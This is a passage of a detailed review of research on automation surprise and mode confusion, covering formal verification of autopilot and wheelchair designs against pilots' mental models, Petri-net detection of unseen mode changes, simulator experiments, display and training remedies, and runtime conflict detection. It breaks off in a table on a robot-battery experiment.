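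In the last change, Rushby disabled the button in the mental model as well as in the autopilot, so the proof applies only to pilots who know that the button does nothing during the levelling-off. A pilot who didn't know would press it and expect the climb to continue. An ignored command is also one of the three design faults that Pizziol and colleagues found in accident analyses.

### Adding a display and a forgetful pilot

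The pilot in this model never forgets anything and never looks at a display. Rushby next added an event called "whoops", which can reverse the value of ideal capture at any moment. It represents a pilot misremembering whether the capture is on. This change alone produces numerous errors.

Rushby then gave the autopilot a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. Before each action, the pilot looks at the light and corrects ideal capture to match it. Rushby also relaxed the rule so that the two machines have to agree only after each of the pilot's actions. Rushby reasoned that pilots need a correct picture to predict what their own actions will do.

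Murphi found no errors in this version, so the design should not, in this sense, surprise a forgetful pilot who follows the light. The earlier result applies to a pilot who never forgets, with or without the light.

But the relaxed rule does not cover pilots who do nothing. A pilot who misremembers the capture as on when it is off has no reason to touch the controls. In the model, such a pilot never checks the light, and the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude. Sarter and Woods had warned about this kind of error, in which a pilot goes wrong by not acting. Rushby separately checked whether the aircraft is in altitude hold whenever it completes a capture in the pilot's mental model. The design passes this check only if the pilot forgets nothing.

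The proof also assumes that pilots look at the light before every action and read it correctly, but most of the pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator missed a mode change.

### Searching by hand

Leveson and Palmer had found the original problem without a model checker. They wrote a formal specification of the relevant parts of the autopilot and read through it for the design faults on Leveson's list, including indirect mode changes, which the machine makes by itself. Looking for such changes led them to ALT CAP and its confusing effect on the capture.

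They did not report that their repair made the altitude hold button disarm the capture, although Rushby found the same flaw in their specification. They did warn that the repair might violate other goals of the autopilot, and that the autopilot's designers would have to check. The third error does not arise in their version, because the pilot pushes the capture button in or pulls it out. Rushby suspects a similar problem there, since the button's position could stop matching the autopilot's state.

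The MD-88 model is tiny, and people reading a larger specification would presumably miss more. They would also have to sort through many harmless indirect mode changes. For instance, when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the autopilot changes from ALT CAP to altitude hold without a command, and pilots expect it to. The analyst needs a description of what the pilot expects to tell this change from the dangerous one.

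Rodriguez and colleagues, from Leveson's own group, came to a similar view. They write that they learned from the MD-88 study that a software specification was not enough to identify such errors. They added a simple model of how the user sees the software, based on manuals and training material, but they do not present it as a model of human thinking.

Checklists are still useful because they take little effort and work on designs that nobody has formalised. One in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) covers whether a display conveys the current mode, how the system works in that mode, its goals, and what will make it change to another mode. The MD-88's display would fail the last test, because a blank window does not show that turning a wheel will cancel the levelling-off.

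### Four causes of mode confusion

A disagreement between two state machines does not show how a person came to expect the wrong thing. Bredereke and Lankenau divide mode confusions into four classes by cause:

- **Knowledge:** the user is wrong about how the machine or its surroundings behave.
- **Abstraction:** the user knows the machine, but leaves out something that matters for safety when simplifying that knowledge for the task at hand.
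- **Observation:** something happens that the user cannot perceive or does not take in.
- **Processing:** the user has a correct model but applies it wrongly, for example by forgetting the current mode.

The kill-the-capture incident could belong to any of the first three. The captain may never have known that ALT CAP disarms the capture, may have known it and disregarded it, or may have missed the blank window. Rushby's basic comparison tests for errors of knowledge, and adding the "whoops" event extends it to one kind of processing error.

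Bredereke and Lankenau also include the user's senses in the model. They tried this on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair at the University of Bremen that the user drives with a joystick while software brakes and steers around obstacles. Lankenau, who had driven it extensively, supplied the mental model.

Describing the user's senses exposed a problem before any search began. The user can't see behind the wheelchair, and its back swings outwards in a curve. The software may therefore brake for or steer away from an obstacle the user doesn't know about. Bredereke and Lankenau suggest a light to show when obstacle avoidance is active.

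They then used FDR, a model checker that tests whether one process conforms to another, to compare the models. The comparison showed that Lankenau wrongly believed the wheels straightened whenever the wheelchair stopped. A user who believes this may not turn the wheels while the wheelchair is stopped, and may then be unable to turn sharply enough to pass an obstacle. Lankenau was an expert user who had read the software's source code, so expertise does not guarantee a correct mental model.

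Their test is also less strict than Rushby's. Rushby requires the autopilot and the mental model to agree exactly about the capture. Bredereke and Lankenau require only that the machine never does something the user has ruled out and never fails to do something the user counts on. A user who knows only that the wheelchair will respond within a certain time will not be surprised by any response within that time. Users are therefore not considered mistaken about what they know they don't know, though Bredereke and Lankenau warn that a user who must keep many possibilities in mind can easily lose track.

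After they resolved the problems, the search covered about 100,000 states and found no more problems. But they resolved some of them by correcting the mental model instead of the wheelchair, so their proof holds only for one well-informed user whose beliefs don't change.

### Whether anyone can know the operator's mental model

The main objection to this work is that nobody can directly observe an operator's mental model. Interviews are of limited help, because people may say they believe one thing and act on another. It is hard to measure even whether someone knows which mode is active. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, question how well this is measured in drivers of automated cars, because researchers often infer what drivers understand from what they do.

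Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, mentions some experimental support for the view that people remember chains of actions that achieve particular goals. They may therefore not think of machines in terms of states. The better they understand a machine, the closer their mental model of it may be to a state machine.

Rushby replies that the purpose is to refute bad designs, which does not require describing any particular mind. A pilot can reasonably expect an armed capture to stay armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude, so a design that violates this expectation needs another look. Analysts can derive such expectations from the manual, the controls and the displays, and by assuming that the machine follows fairly simple and regular rules. Rushby also argues that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that "no plausible mental model" fits them.

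The best support for this claim is a different autopilot, which Rushby (2001) analyses in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*. An aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet and enters its capture mode at 25,000. At 26,000 feet, the pilot selects a new altitude:

| New altitude selected | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs and levels off there |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs and levels off there |
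| 25,500 feet | Descends and levels off there |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

A pilot who had seen the first three cases would expect the aircraft to descend in the fourth. But the autopilot compares the new altitude with the one at which it entered capture mode, and ends the capture if the new altitude is lower. In 1989 a crew climbing through 26,500 feet was told to descend to 24,000 and selected that altitude. The aircraft kept climbing, and the crew didn't notice until it reached 28,500 feet, when air traffic control asked for their altitude.

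Even a pilot who followed the training manual would expect the aircraft to climb without limit in the third case, where it actually descends. No other model based on the displays could do better, because the altitude that decides the outcome is not displayed. A pilot could in theory note the altimeter reading when the mode changes, but Rushby considers this unrealistic. This is enough to show that the design is faulty, without any evidence about what a particular pilot believed.

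This reply works only if a search finds an error. Finding none means just that the design fits the expectations the analyst chose. Rushby therefore proposes testing a simplified mental model as well as the one in the manual. The simplifications come from the psychologist Denis Javaux, who suggested that people forget transitions they rarely encounter and merge similar rules into one. Lankenau's mistake about the wheels was an example of merging rules. Designers would revise the machine until it agreed with both models.

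Cui's *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic* handles the vagueness of mental models by building them with a logic in which statements can be partly true. The analyst still has to decide which expectations are plausible, as do researchers who model what plan an operator expects from a robot. Pizziol and colleagues avoid this decision by using Petri nets that assume no separate mental model. Rushby's evidence also has a gap, because the 2001 papers report success on three airliner autopilots that were all already known to surprise pilots.

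### Attention, workload and models written by AI

Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover difficulty in recalling the right mental model or excessive demands on attention. As a rough substitute for measuring workload, Rushby suggests counting the states in the simplest mental model that keeps up with the machine. If the model needs many states, the machine may be too complex to operate reliably. A count of autopilot states reflects the machine's complexity but would miss other demands on the pilot, such as the several alarms that 737 MAX crews had to deal with at once.

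These omissions may matter more than the errors the method can find. Bredereke and Lankenau's *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002) reports that Hourizi and Johnson doubted that avoiding mode confusions would by itself reduce crashes. They argued that the underlying problem is that users do not perceive enough to keep track of the mode.

Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, studied an incident in which an Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew of Tarom flight 381. They found that such a system was difficult to analyze with model checking alone, and added a simulation of the pilots and the automation.

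Other researchers are trying to express more of human thinking in a form that a model checker can search. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) translates models of human thought into state machines and tests, for example, whether the modelled reasoning ends and reaches its goal. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) derives a state machine of the human from simulations instead of having an analyst write it. Both approaches could eventually make the model of the pilot in Rushby's comparison more realistic. But a person's reasoning can reach its goal and still rest on a false belief about the autopilot, so analysts would still need to compare the pilot's state machine with the autopilot's.

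Language models are making formal models easier to write. In Dolog, Larsen and colleagues' *UPPAAi* (2026), a user describes a system in conversation, a language model proposes and explains a formal model, and the established model checker UPPAAL verifies it. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) generates a state machine for an underwater vehicle from its requirements and uses FDR to check, among other things, that the state machine cannot get stuck. This differs from Rushby's test, since his model of the original MD-88 autopilot never gets stuck but still misleads the pilot.

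The generated models are sometimes wrong. In *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026), the better of two language models from 2024 scored about 0.70 out of 1 on a measure that combines correctness and completeness, and it tended to leave components out. Newer language models make subtler mistakes. *RealEmbedBench* (2026) examined 50 incorrect answers on state machine tasks and found cases where the language model had included the right condition but checked it in the wrong state. This kind of mistake could hide the kill-the-capture problem or create it, because the original autopilot and Leveson and Palmer's repair differ mainly in when the capture disarms.

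People or software can correct such mistakes. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review covering seven papers on generating models for model checking, describes one team that corrected the models by hand before checking them. *PAT-Agent* (2025) automates the corrections by returning the model checker's counterexamples to the language model until every result matches what the user specified.

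Automatic repair suits a user who already knows what the results should be, but an analyst looking for automation surprises does not know this. If the analyst specified that the autopilot must always agree with the mental model, the software could change its description of the autopilot until the two matched, hiding a surprise that still exists in the aircraft. The analyst would first have to check the description against the real autopilot, then keep it fixed while searching for disagreements.

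## Finding mode changes the operator cannot see

Pizziol and colleagues put the machine and the operator into one diagram, a Petri net. They record only which changes of state the operator has had a chance to learn about, so they do not have to decide which beliefs about the machine are plausible, which Rushby's method requires. They then search the diagram for changes the operator has had no chance to learn about.

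### Places, tokens and transitions

A Petri net has two kinds of node. Places, usually drawn as circles, stand for conditions such as "the autopilot is climbing". Transitions, usually drawn as bars, stand for events such as "the pilot presses the level-off button". Each arrow runs from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. A token in a place, drawn as a dot, means that the condition currently holds.

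A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds enough tokens. In the version that Pizziol and colleagues use, the event attached to the transition must also occur. Firing takes tokens from the places before the transition and puts tokens in the places after it. If M(p) is the number of tokens in place p, F(p,t) the number that transition t takes from p, and B(p,t) the number it puts there, then t can fire only if M(p) ≥ F(p,t) for every place. Afterwards the number of tokens in each place is:

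*M′(p) = M(p) − F(p,t) + B(p,t)*

In the nets below, each transition takes or adds at most one token per place.

For example, when a giver hands a parcel to a receiver, the transition "hand over" needs one token in "giver holds the parcel" and another in "receiver's hands are free". When it fires, both tokens disappear and new ones appear in "giver's hands are free" and "receiver holds the parcel". If the receiver's hands are full, the transition cannot fire.

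A state machine is in one state at a time, whereas the state of a Petri net is the arrangement of all its tokens. An analyst can therefore give the operator and the machine one token each, let the tokens move separately, and still include steps that require both tokens.

A transition is dead when no sequence of events that can still occur would supply the tokens it needs. Pizziol and colleagues call this a deadlock, although that word more often means that no transition in the net can fire. In their examples, the aircraft keeps flying and other events can still occur.

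### One token for the machine and one for the operator

Suppose a device has two states, S1 and S2. The net has four places: m1 and m2 for the machine's actual state, and p1 and p2 for the state the pilot can be aware of. Tokens start in m1 and p1.

A command always moves the pilot's token, because Pizziol and colleagues assume that pilots know what they have just done. An automatic change moves it only if the pilot perceives a signal.

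In a sound design, the only way from S1 to S2 is a shared transition that takes the tokens from m1 and p1 and puts tokens in m2 and p2. If the design also has an automatic transition that moves the token from m1 to m2, with no arrow to or from the pilot's places, the tokens are in m2 and p1 after it fires. The shared transition is then dead because it needs a token in m1, and a dead shared transition is the formal sign of conflict.

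A dead transition means that the pilot and the autopilot can no longer go from S1 to S2 together, even though the pilot can still press the button.

The net looks the same whether the automatic transition is hidden (not signalled) or unseen (signalled but missed). Pizziol and colleagues treat a hidden transition as a design deficiency and an unseen one as a potential vulnerability, because noticing it depends on the pilot's attention.

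### The drone that flew to the wrong waypoint

In July 2011, researchers at Onera, the French aerospace laboratory, were testing the planning software of an unmanned helicopter called Ressac. They did not set out to study surprises. The plan had three phases: fly to waypoint alpha, then beta, then gamma. One pilot sat at the ground control station and another stood in the field. A third, the safety pilot, could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation. About a dozen other people were checking the mission or doing other jobs.

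Normally, when the drone reached alpha, the software moved to phase 2 and sent a message to the ground station. The team's procedure then also moved to phase 2. Pizziol and colleagues later drew a net in which this message moves the team's token from phase 1 to phase 2 only if the team also has a token in "autopilot".

The design allowed phase changes only while the drone was on autopilot. But the software could not read the safety pilot's switch, so its own token stayed in "autopilot" while a person was flying. Each cell in this table shows where one token was:

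| Event | Team's control mode | Team's phase | Software's control mode | Software's phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone flies towards alpha | Autopilot | 1 | Autopilot | 1 |
| Rain starts and the safety pilot takes over | Manual | 1 | Autopilot | 1 |
| While trying to land, the safety pilot flies over alpha | Manual | 1 | Autopilot | **2** |
| The software sends its message | Manual | 1 | Autopilot | 2 |
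| The rain stops and the safety pilot hands back control | Autopilot | **1** | Autopilot | **2** |

The message has no effect on the team's token because the procedure stopped when the safety pilot took over. The message is gone by the time the team is back on autopilot, and the software will not send it again because the drone has already reached alpha. As a result, the transition that would move the team to phase 2 can no longer fire.

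The drone headed for beta. The team expected it to resume its flight to alpha, thought it had failed, and began to panic. Nobody on the team interpreted its behaviour correctly.

The net here uses one set of tokens for the whole team, covering both the ground station's display and the safety pilot's actions. But one person flew over alpha while another followed the phases on a screen, so separate tokens for each could show more exactly where the information stopped.

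Pizziol and colleagues classify the change of phase as hidden, even though the software sent a message. By the definitions in their later paper, the change would be unseen if the message appeared on the ground station's screen and nobody took it in. Designers can fix a hidden change by adding the missing message, but a message that appears while the team is trying to land in the rain needs to stay on the screen or reappear when the autopilot resumes.

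### Why search for dead transitions

A reader can see that phase 1 and phase 2 in the last row of the table contradict each other. In the net, though, they are separate places belonging to different agents, and the rules of Petri nets allow tokens in both. To find such contradictions by their meaning, an analyst would have to list every combination of places that makes no sense, which Pizziol and colleagues consider "hardly possible".

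The list grows quickly because each added variable multiplies the number of combinations. An autopilot that can climb, stay level or descend, and can be on or off, has six combinations of settings. Pairing them with the same six on the pilot's side gives 36 combinations, and in 30 of them the two sides don't match. The analyst would also have to decide which mismatches matter. A program can find a dead transition from the arrows and tokens, without any information about what the labels mean.

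This advantage is smaller when both sides have the same states, because a single rule requiring them to match covers every disagreement. Rushby used such a rule for the altitude capture. The search for dead transitions is more useful in cases like the drone's, where the team's procedure included an emergency mode that had no counterpart in the software.

Some transitions are dead for harmless reasons. If a mission never returns to phase 1, the step from phase 1 to phase 2 is dead once it has happened normally. To help separate these cases from conflicts, Pizziol and colleagues use the second stage of their 2014 method to check whether the part of the net around each dead transition matches a known pattern of conflict.

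Other researchers use Petri nets to model what agents know and are supposed to do, rather than the events they miss. *Toward a Petri Net Based Approach to Support Risk Analysis of Dissonances* models goals and the conditions for pursuing them to search for opposing goals, such as those of a driver and the car's assistance systems. *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* adds each agent's competence and availability. These nets could reveal a logical conflict, which the two-token method is not designed to find.

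### The three patterns as nets

A small net represents each of the three design faults that Pizziol and colleagues collected from accident analyses: automatic changes, cancelled commands and side effects. In the table, "m1 + p1 → m2 + p2" means that a transition takes tokens from m1 and p1 and puts tokens in m2 and p2.

| Pattern | What fires | Tokens afterwards | Dead transition |
|---|---|---|---|
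| Automatic change | The autopilot changes state: m1 → m2 | m2, p1 | m1 + p1 → m2 + p2, because m1 is empty |
| Cancelled command | The pilot gives a command: m1 + p1 → m2 + p2. The autopilot then reverses it: m2 → m1 | m1, p2 | m1 + p1 → m2 + p2, because p1 is empty |
| Side effect | The pilot's command changes one setting for both agents and another for the autopilot only: m1 + p1 + m3 → m2 + p2 + m4 | m2, p2, m4, p3 | m3 + p3 → m4 + p4, because m3 is empty |

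In the last row, states 1 and 2 might belong to the lateral guidance and states 3 and 4 to the vertical guidance. The pilot is right about the setting they changed but wrong about the other.

All three nets contain a transition that moves one of the machine's tokens without moving the pilot's matching token, and Pizziol and colleagues treat the second and third nets as variants of the first. These nets are small enough for an analyst to see the missing arrow without a search. A search becomes worthwhile when several settings interact, so that a change in one makes a change in another possible.

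### Predictions for an autopilot

To test the method, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot from features of several real ones and modelled its speed, its vertical speed and whether it was connected. Three transitions were certain to lead to a deadlock:

- **Climbing instead of staying level.** If the aircraft is level and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot climbs at 1,000 feet per minute to slow it down. The pilot's token stays in "level".
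- **Disconnecting.** If the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed, the autopilot disconnects. The pilot's token stays in "on".
- **Levelling off instead of descending.** If the aircraft is descending and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the same protection calls for a climb. But the selected altitude is below the aircraft, and another rule makes the autopilot level off when the vertical speed and the selected altitude are inconsistent. The pilot's token stays in "descend".

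All three match the pattern for automatic changes. The experiment that followed therefore did not test the patterns for cancelled commands or side effects.

None of the three changes is strictly hidden either, because each produces some sign on the displays. For example, when the autopilot starts to climb, the new vertical speed appears in red. Pizziol and colleagues assumed that pilots would not notice this because the feedback was poor. The analysis shows what happens if pilots miss a signal, but the analyst must first judge which signals they will miss.

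### Ten pilots in a simulator

The ten light-aircraft pilots in the experiment worked on the campus of ISAE, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse. They had between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience, averaging about 3,000.

The pilots were unusually well prepared for the 15-minute test flight. A 20-minute tutorial covered the autopilot's normal and abnormal behaviour and illustrated each abnormal event with a real flight in which it had confused a crew. After reciting the autopilot's logic, the pilots practised in the simulator for an hour. During this practice, the experimenters provoked all three of the predicted problems, and each pilot had to explain them and recover. The experimenters also told the pilots that the test was about abnormal situations and that they would face some.

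The first problem was the unwanted climb towards an aircraft 600 feet above. It came soon after takeoff, when air traffic control had told the pilot to accelerate to 176 knots, close to the 180-knot limit, and then to level off. Pilots had to stay at least 500 feet below the other aircraft, so they failed if they climbed more than 100 feet too high.

The second problem came near the end of a climb to 11,000 feet. At 10,700 feet a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft kept climbing. The pilot could correct this by pressing the autopilot button. Straying more than 500 feet from the assigned altitude counted as a failure.

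About five minutes later, the pilot was descending to 5,000 feet when air traffic control asked for 325 knots, 5 knots below the limit. The autopilot levelled off. The margin was again 500 feet, measured from the planned descent.

| Problem | Pilots who faced it | Noticed it | Took a relevant action | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing instead of staying level | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnecting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
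| Levelling off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Besides the pilot who avoided the first problem by slowing down, another never met the third because they did not follow the speed instruction.

The pilots said they missed the first problem because they were still in the initial climb and busy entering air traffic control's instructions into the autopilot. By the second problem, the aircraft was close to its assigned altitude, so they were watching the altimeter and noticed that its reading kept rising. That they caught the problem this way is little evidence of whether the signs of disconnection were adequate.

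Half the pilots took at least 18 seconds to do anything relevant about the disconnection, but acting sooner did not guarantee success. Two of the three who failed had acted within 9 seconds, sooner than most of those who succeeded.

Eight pilots noticed the third problem, but five of them found no relevant action, and only one pilot said they had understood it. This is a poor result, because the pilots had explained the same behaviour to the experimenters shortly before.

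According to the paper's abstract, eight pilots did not notice the first problem, but the table of results lists seven. The abstract's figure matches the pilots' own accounts in the debriefing. For the table, the experimenters counted pilots as noticing if they took a relevant action during the flight or said something like "What is going on here?" One of the pilots who climbed too far met this test without taking a relevant action, presumably by making a remark. Also according to the abstract, every pilot noticed the third problem, but the table lists one who did not. Neither discrepancy changes the number of pilots who solved the problems.

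### How well the experiment supports the method

Eight of nine pilots failed to solve the first problem, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 99.7% for the failure rate. If these nine were typical of similar pilots with the same training, between half and nearly all such pilots would fail it. The interval for the third problem is the same. The interval for the second problem, which three of ten failed, is about 7% to 65%.

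Pizziol and colleagues report that the number of pilots who solved each of the three problems differed significantly (Cochran's Q = 6.4, p < 0.05). They calculated Q from the eight pilots who faced all three. The usual formula is only approximate for so few people, and an exact calculation gives a probability of 0.049, just below the conventional threshold.

Even if the difference is real, its cause is uncertain. Every pilot met the problems in the same order, so by the third they may have become more alert or more tired. The first problem also came at the busiest time and had the strictest criterion. At 1,000 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs 100 feet in 6 seconds, while an aircraft that should be descending at that rate takes 30 seconds to stray 500 feet from its path. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the order and that each problem needs testing at different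 workloads.

*"Automation Surprise" in Aviation* (Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment that removes part of the doubt about order. Peysakhovich (2016) describes it in detail in *Study of pupil diameter and eye movements to enhance flight safety*. Sixteen pilots flew with the same autopilot logic and faced only the third problem, with another aircraft at their altitude. Fourteen noticed that something was wrong, but only seven understood it and began the right recovery within 30 seconds. The problem was therefore hard even for pilots who had not just been through two others. The success rate was higher than the one in nine of the earlier study, but both groups were small and the later study required only that pilots begin the recovery in time.

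The pilots also wore eye trackers. In the first 15 seconds of the conflict, they made more rapid eye movements and short fixations, and fewer long fixations, than during a normal period earlier in the flight. Peysakhovich interprets this as the pilots searching the displays at the expense of taking in the information on them. The pilots could resolve the conflict simply by selecting a lower speed.

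In the 2014 experiment, Pizziol and colleagues did not test a comparison set of automatic changes that their analysis had classified as safe. If pilots missed those changes just as often, the net would have predicted trouble no better than a list of everything the autopilot does by itself. The standard for success was also low, since the hypothesis counted as confirmed if a conflict occurred and some pilots failed to solve it.

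Pizziol and colleagues nevertheless say that the method produces "no false positives", because it detects only conflicts that may remain unsolved. The word "may" makes this claim hard to refute, since the second problem still counts as a correct prediction even though seven of ten pilots solved it. The claim also holds only if the net describes the autopilot accurately, pilots can miss the signal, and the resulting mismatch matters to the flight. If a signal is so clear that pilots always perceive it, their token moves and the predicted conflict does not occur.

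Failures that affect only a minority of pilots still matter in aviation, where a catastrophic event must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. A problem that three trained pilots in ten fail to solve could be unacceptable even if it seldom arises. But the analysis treats all dead transitions alike, so a designer still needs experiments to find out which ones are urgent.

Pizziol and colleagues do not claim that the method finds every conflict. Its patterns came from known accidents, and the pilot modelled in the net can miss a signal but not misunderstand one. Some mode changes that the pilot misses also leave no dead transition. For example, an autopilot might go from S1 to S2 and later return to S1 by itself. The shared transition can then fire again, so it was never dead, but the pilot may have given a dangerous command while the autopilot was in S2.

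### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the operator and the machine to share the decision to change state. Pizziol and colleagues remove the automatic transition from the net, so the machine can change state only in a step that includes the operator. Two human pilots do something similar when one hands over the controls and the other confirms having them. For the drone, the software could have asked the ground pilot to confirm each new phase. Sharing the decision prevents the mismatch, but it makes the machine wait for a person. An autopilot cannot wait when the aircraft has just exceeded its maximum speed, because autopilot control laws cannot fly an aircraft outside its permitted range of speeds.

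If the machine has to act alone, it can report the change. In the net, the automatic transition then also moves the operator's token. On a real flight the operator may miss or misread the report, which Pizziol and colleagues represent with uncertain tokens. In a simulator study, *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) found that aspects of the feedback delayed pilots' detection of flight path disturbances and so made them worse. Pilots seldom diagnosed the cause, because they lacked knowledge or time. A better report could therefore help pilots correct the flight path sooner, even if they never learn why the change happened.

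Designers can also change the logic, which Pizziol and colleagues regard as apparently the most effective option where possible, since it does not rely on anyone's attention. If Ressac's software had been able to read the safety pilot's switch, it could have stayed in phase 1 during manual flight and then resumed the route the team expected. But a new rule can create another surprise, as Rushby found when repairing the altitude capture. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods That Integrate Human Factors Into Automation Design*, therefore use automated searches to compare options for an autopilot while it is still being designed. Pizziol (2013), in *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems*, adds a check on how far operators can reverse the effects of their own actions, which would help with errors that no warning prevents.

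Another remedy is to display the reason for a change, which should help most when pilots notice something wrong but cannot explain it, as in the third problem. Pizziol and colleagues did not test their proposed message about excessive speed, but an earlier experiment tested a related idea. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) replaced part of the mode display in an MD-11 simulator. The standard display showed how the autopilot was controlling the aircraft, using the labels "PITCH" and "IDLE" for more than three kinds of behaviour, whereas the new display named the behaviour itself.

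For example, the autopilot may descend with idle engines for either of two reasons. If air traffic control kept the aircraft high for too long, the autopilot flies faster to get back to its planned path. If the planned path was too steep, it holds its speed until the path flattens out. On the standard display, only the target speed distinguishes the two cases. The new display showed "LATE DESCENT" for the first and "DESCENT OVERSPEED" for the second.

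Feary and colleagues divided 27 MD-11 pilots into three groups and stopped the simulated flight eight times to question them. One task was to predict what the mode display would show next. All the pilots also took the same quiz about the aircraft's current speed target, altitude target and behaviour.

| Group | Average hours on the MD-11 | Correct predictions of the next display | Correct answers about the current situation |
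|---|---|---|---|
| Standard display, no extra training | 1,672 | 79% | 65% |
| Standard display, extra training | 1,022 | 86% | 70% |
| New display, extra training | 604 | 91% | 80% |

The group with the new display did best despite having the least experience on the aircraft, which makes the result more convincing. But the prediction task was not quite equal, because pilots with the new display had to choose one behaviour name, which counted twice, while the others had to choose two separate mode labels. The quiz is a fairer comparison, and the group with the new display also did significantly better on it than the group with neither aid. The simulator was paused while the pilots answered, so the experiment does not show that they could have used the information in the few seconds available in the first of Pizziol and colleagues' problems.

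Training is the easiest remedy to introduce for aircraft already in service. Feary and colleagues' training took up to two hours on a laptop, and most pilots rated it good or excellent. Those who had only the training predicted the next display somewhat better than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about nine pilots per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Pizziol and colleagues recommend recurrent training to complement the other remedies. Their pilots had practised recovering from the exact problems they would face, yet eight of the nine who faced the first problem failed to solve it, and eight of the nine who faced the third also failed.

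## Detecting a conflict in operation and deciding who gives way

A designer's Petri net can show that pilots might miss a mode change. To detect whether a particular pilot has missed one, software has to monitor both the machine and the operator while they are working.

Tessier and Dehais divide this job into three estimates: the state of the machine, the state of the operator, and the state of the interaction between them. Sensors provide most of the machine's state, such as its mode, speed and alarms. The operator's use of the controls gives evidence about the interaction. It is much harder to estimate what the operator has noticed and how much attention they have left, because no sensor measures either directly. According to Tessier and Dehais, designers often avoid the problem by treating the operator as infallible.

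These estimates can reveal a conflict if the states are inconsistent with each other, as when a transition in the net goes dead. They can also reveal one if the measurements match a known pattern of trouble, such as an operator looking at only one part of the screen.

### Comparing the operator's actions with the plan

In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron used a program that records the flight parameters every second and compares them with a written description of the mission. The description lists the pilot's goals, the actions and conditions that belong to each goal, and the few conditions each goal requires.

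To land at Francazal, an airfield near Toulouse, the pilot should have the right radio frequency and course, the landing gear down, the flaps at setting 2 and good visibility. Only the visibility is essential. If the pilot approaches in fog with the flaps at setting 3, the program finds two departures from the plan but reports a conflict only for the fog, because an aircraft can land safely with the flaps at 3. Without this filter the program would raise constant alarms, since crews often depart from their plans without harm.

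*Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, 2005) describes a later design that also predicts what should happen next. It tracks the aircraft with a Petri net in which many tokens carry slightly different estimates of speed and altitude, and it drops the estimates that new measurements contradict. Other tokens represent the settings the crew have chosen.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 21,000 feet when a jet stream pushes it over its speed limit and the autopilot disconnects. The crew should extend the speed brakes, slow to 300 knots and re-engage the autopilot. The disconnection starts a timer, and there are three possible outcomes:

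- The crew complete the procedure before the timer runs out, and the program returns to normal.
- The timer runs out with the speed brakes extended and the autopilot still off. The program reports a conflict, because the crew may have forgotten to re-engage it.
- The crew re-engage the autopilot after the aircraft has passed 21,000 feet. The autopilot enters vertical speed mode and would keep climbing indefinitely. The program predicted no such combination of settings, so it reports a conflict.

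Dehais and colleagues had not yet tested this design with pilots. Its main attraction is that it needs no theory of what the crew believe. For the same reason, it can't distinguish between a crew who deliberately depart from the procedure and a crew who have forgotten it. It would also miss a crew who follow the procedure correctly without understanding the automation.

### Allowing for a message that the operator missed

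In the nets of the previous section, the operator's token either moves or stays where it is. A program running during the flight cannot track the operator with that certainty, because it can record that it displayed a message but not whether anyone read it.

Pizziol and colleagues use a step called pseudo-firing to represent doubt about whether the operator knows that the machine has changed state. When the machine goes from S1 to S2 and reports the change, the operator gets an uncertain token in each state, because the operator may know that the machine is in S2 or may still believe it is in S1.

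Later evidence can resolve the uncertainty. If the Ressac drone had reported the start of phase 2 in this way, the ground pilot's token would have been uncertain between phases 1 and 2. A reply confirming phase 2 would have moved the token to that phase, while a command that made sense only in phase 1 would have revealed the conflict. Pizziol and colleagues proposed an estimator that would resolve such uncertainty using the operator's actions and physical state, but left it to later work.

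The difficult case is an operator who does nothing, as supervisors often do when a machine is working properly. The program then needs some other sign that the operator has received the message, such as where the operator is looking.

### Operators who fix on one task

Attentional tunnelling occurs when someone concentrates so hard on one task or display that they miss everything else, including alarms. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which the French accident investigation office blames it for more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes.

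The ISAE robot experiment, in which a battery failure sent the robot back to base while its operator was steering, was designed to provoke such a conflict. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) gives the fuller account. The 23 participants worked at ISAE or Onera. Each watched the robot drive itself to a search area, then took over with a joystick to read the writing on a target. At that point an experimenter triggered the battery failure.

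The interface showed the change in three places. The battery icon turned orange, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The participants had practised this failure, and their instructions were to let the robot leave immediately.

Twelve participants saw only these ordinary alerts, and eight of them kept trying to read the target. The robot's behaviour surprised all eight, and they said they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen.

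The other 11 participants also received what Dehais and colleagues call a cognitive countermeasure. The camera picture disappeared for one second, and then a message explaining the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds. The picture returned with the message across it for three more seconds. The countermeasure removes what operators are looking at because an extra alarm is of little use to someone who cannot turn away from a task.

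| During the battery failure | Ordinary alerts only | With the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
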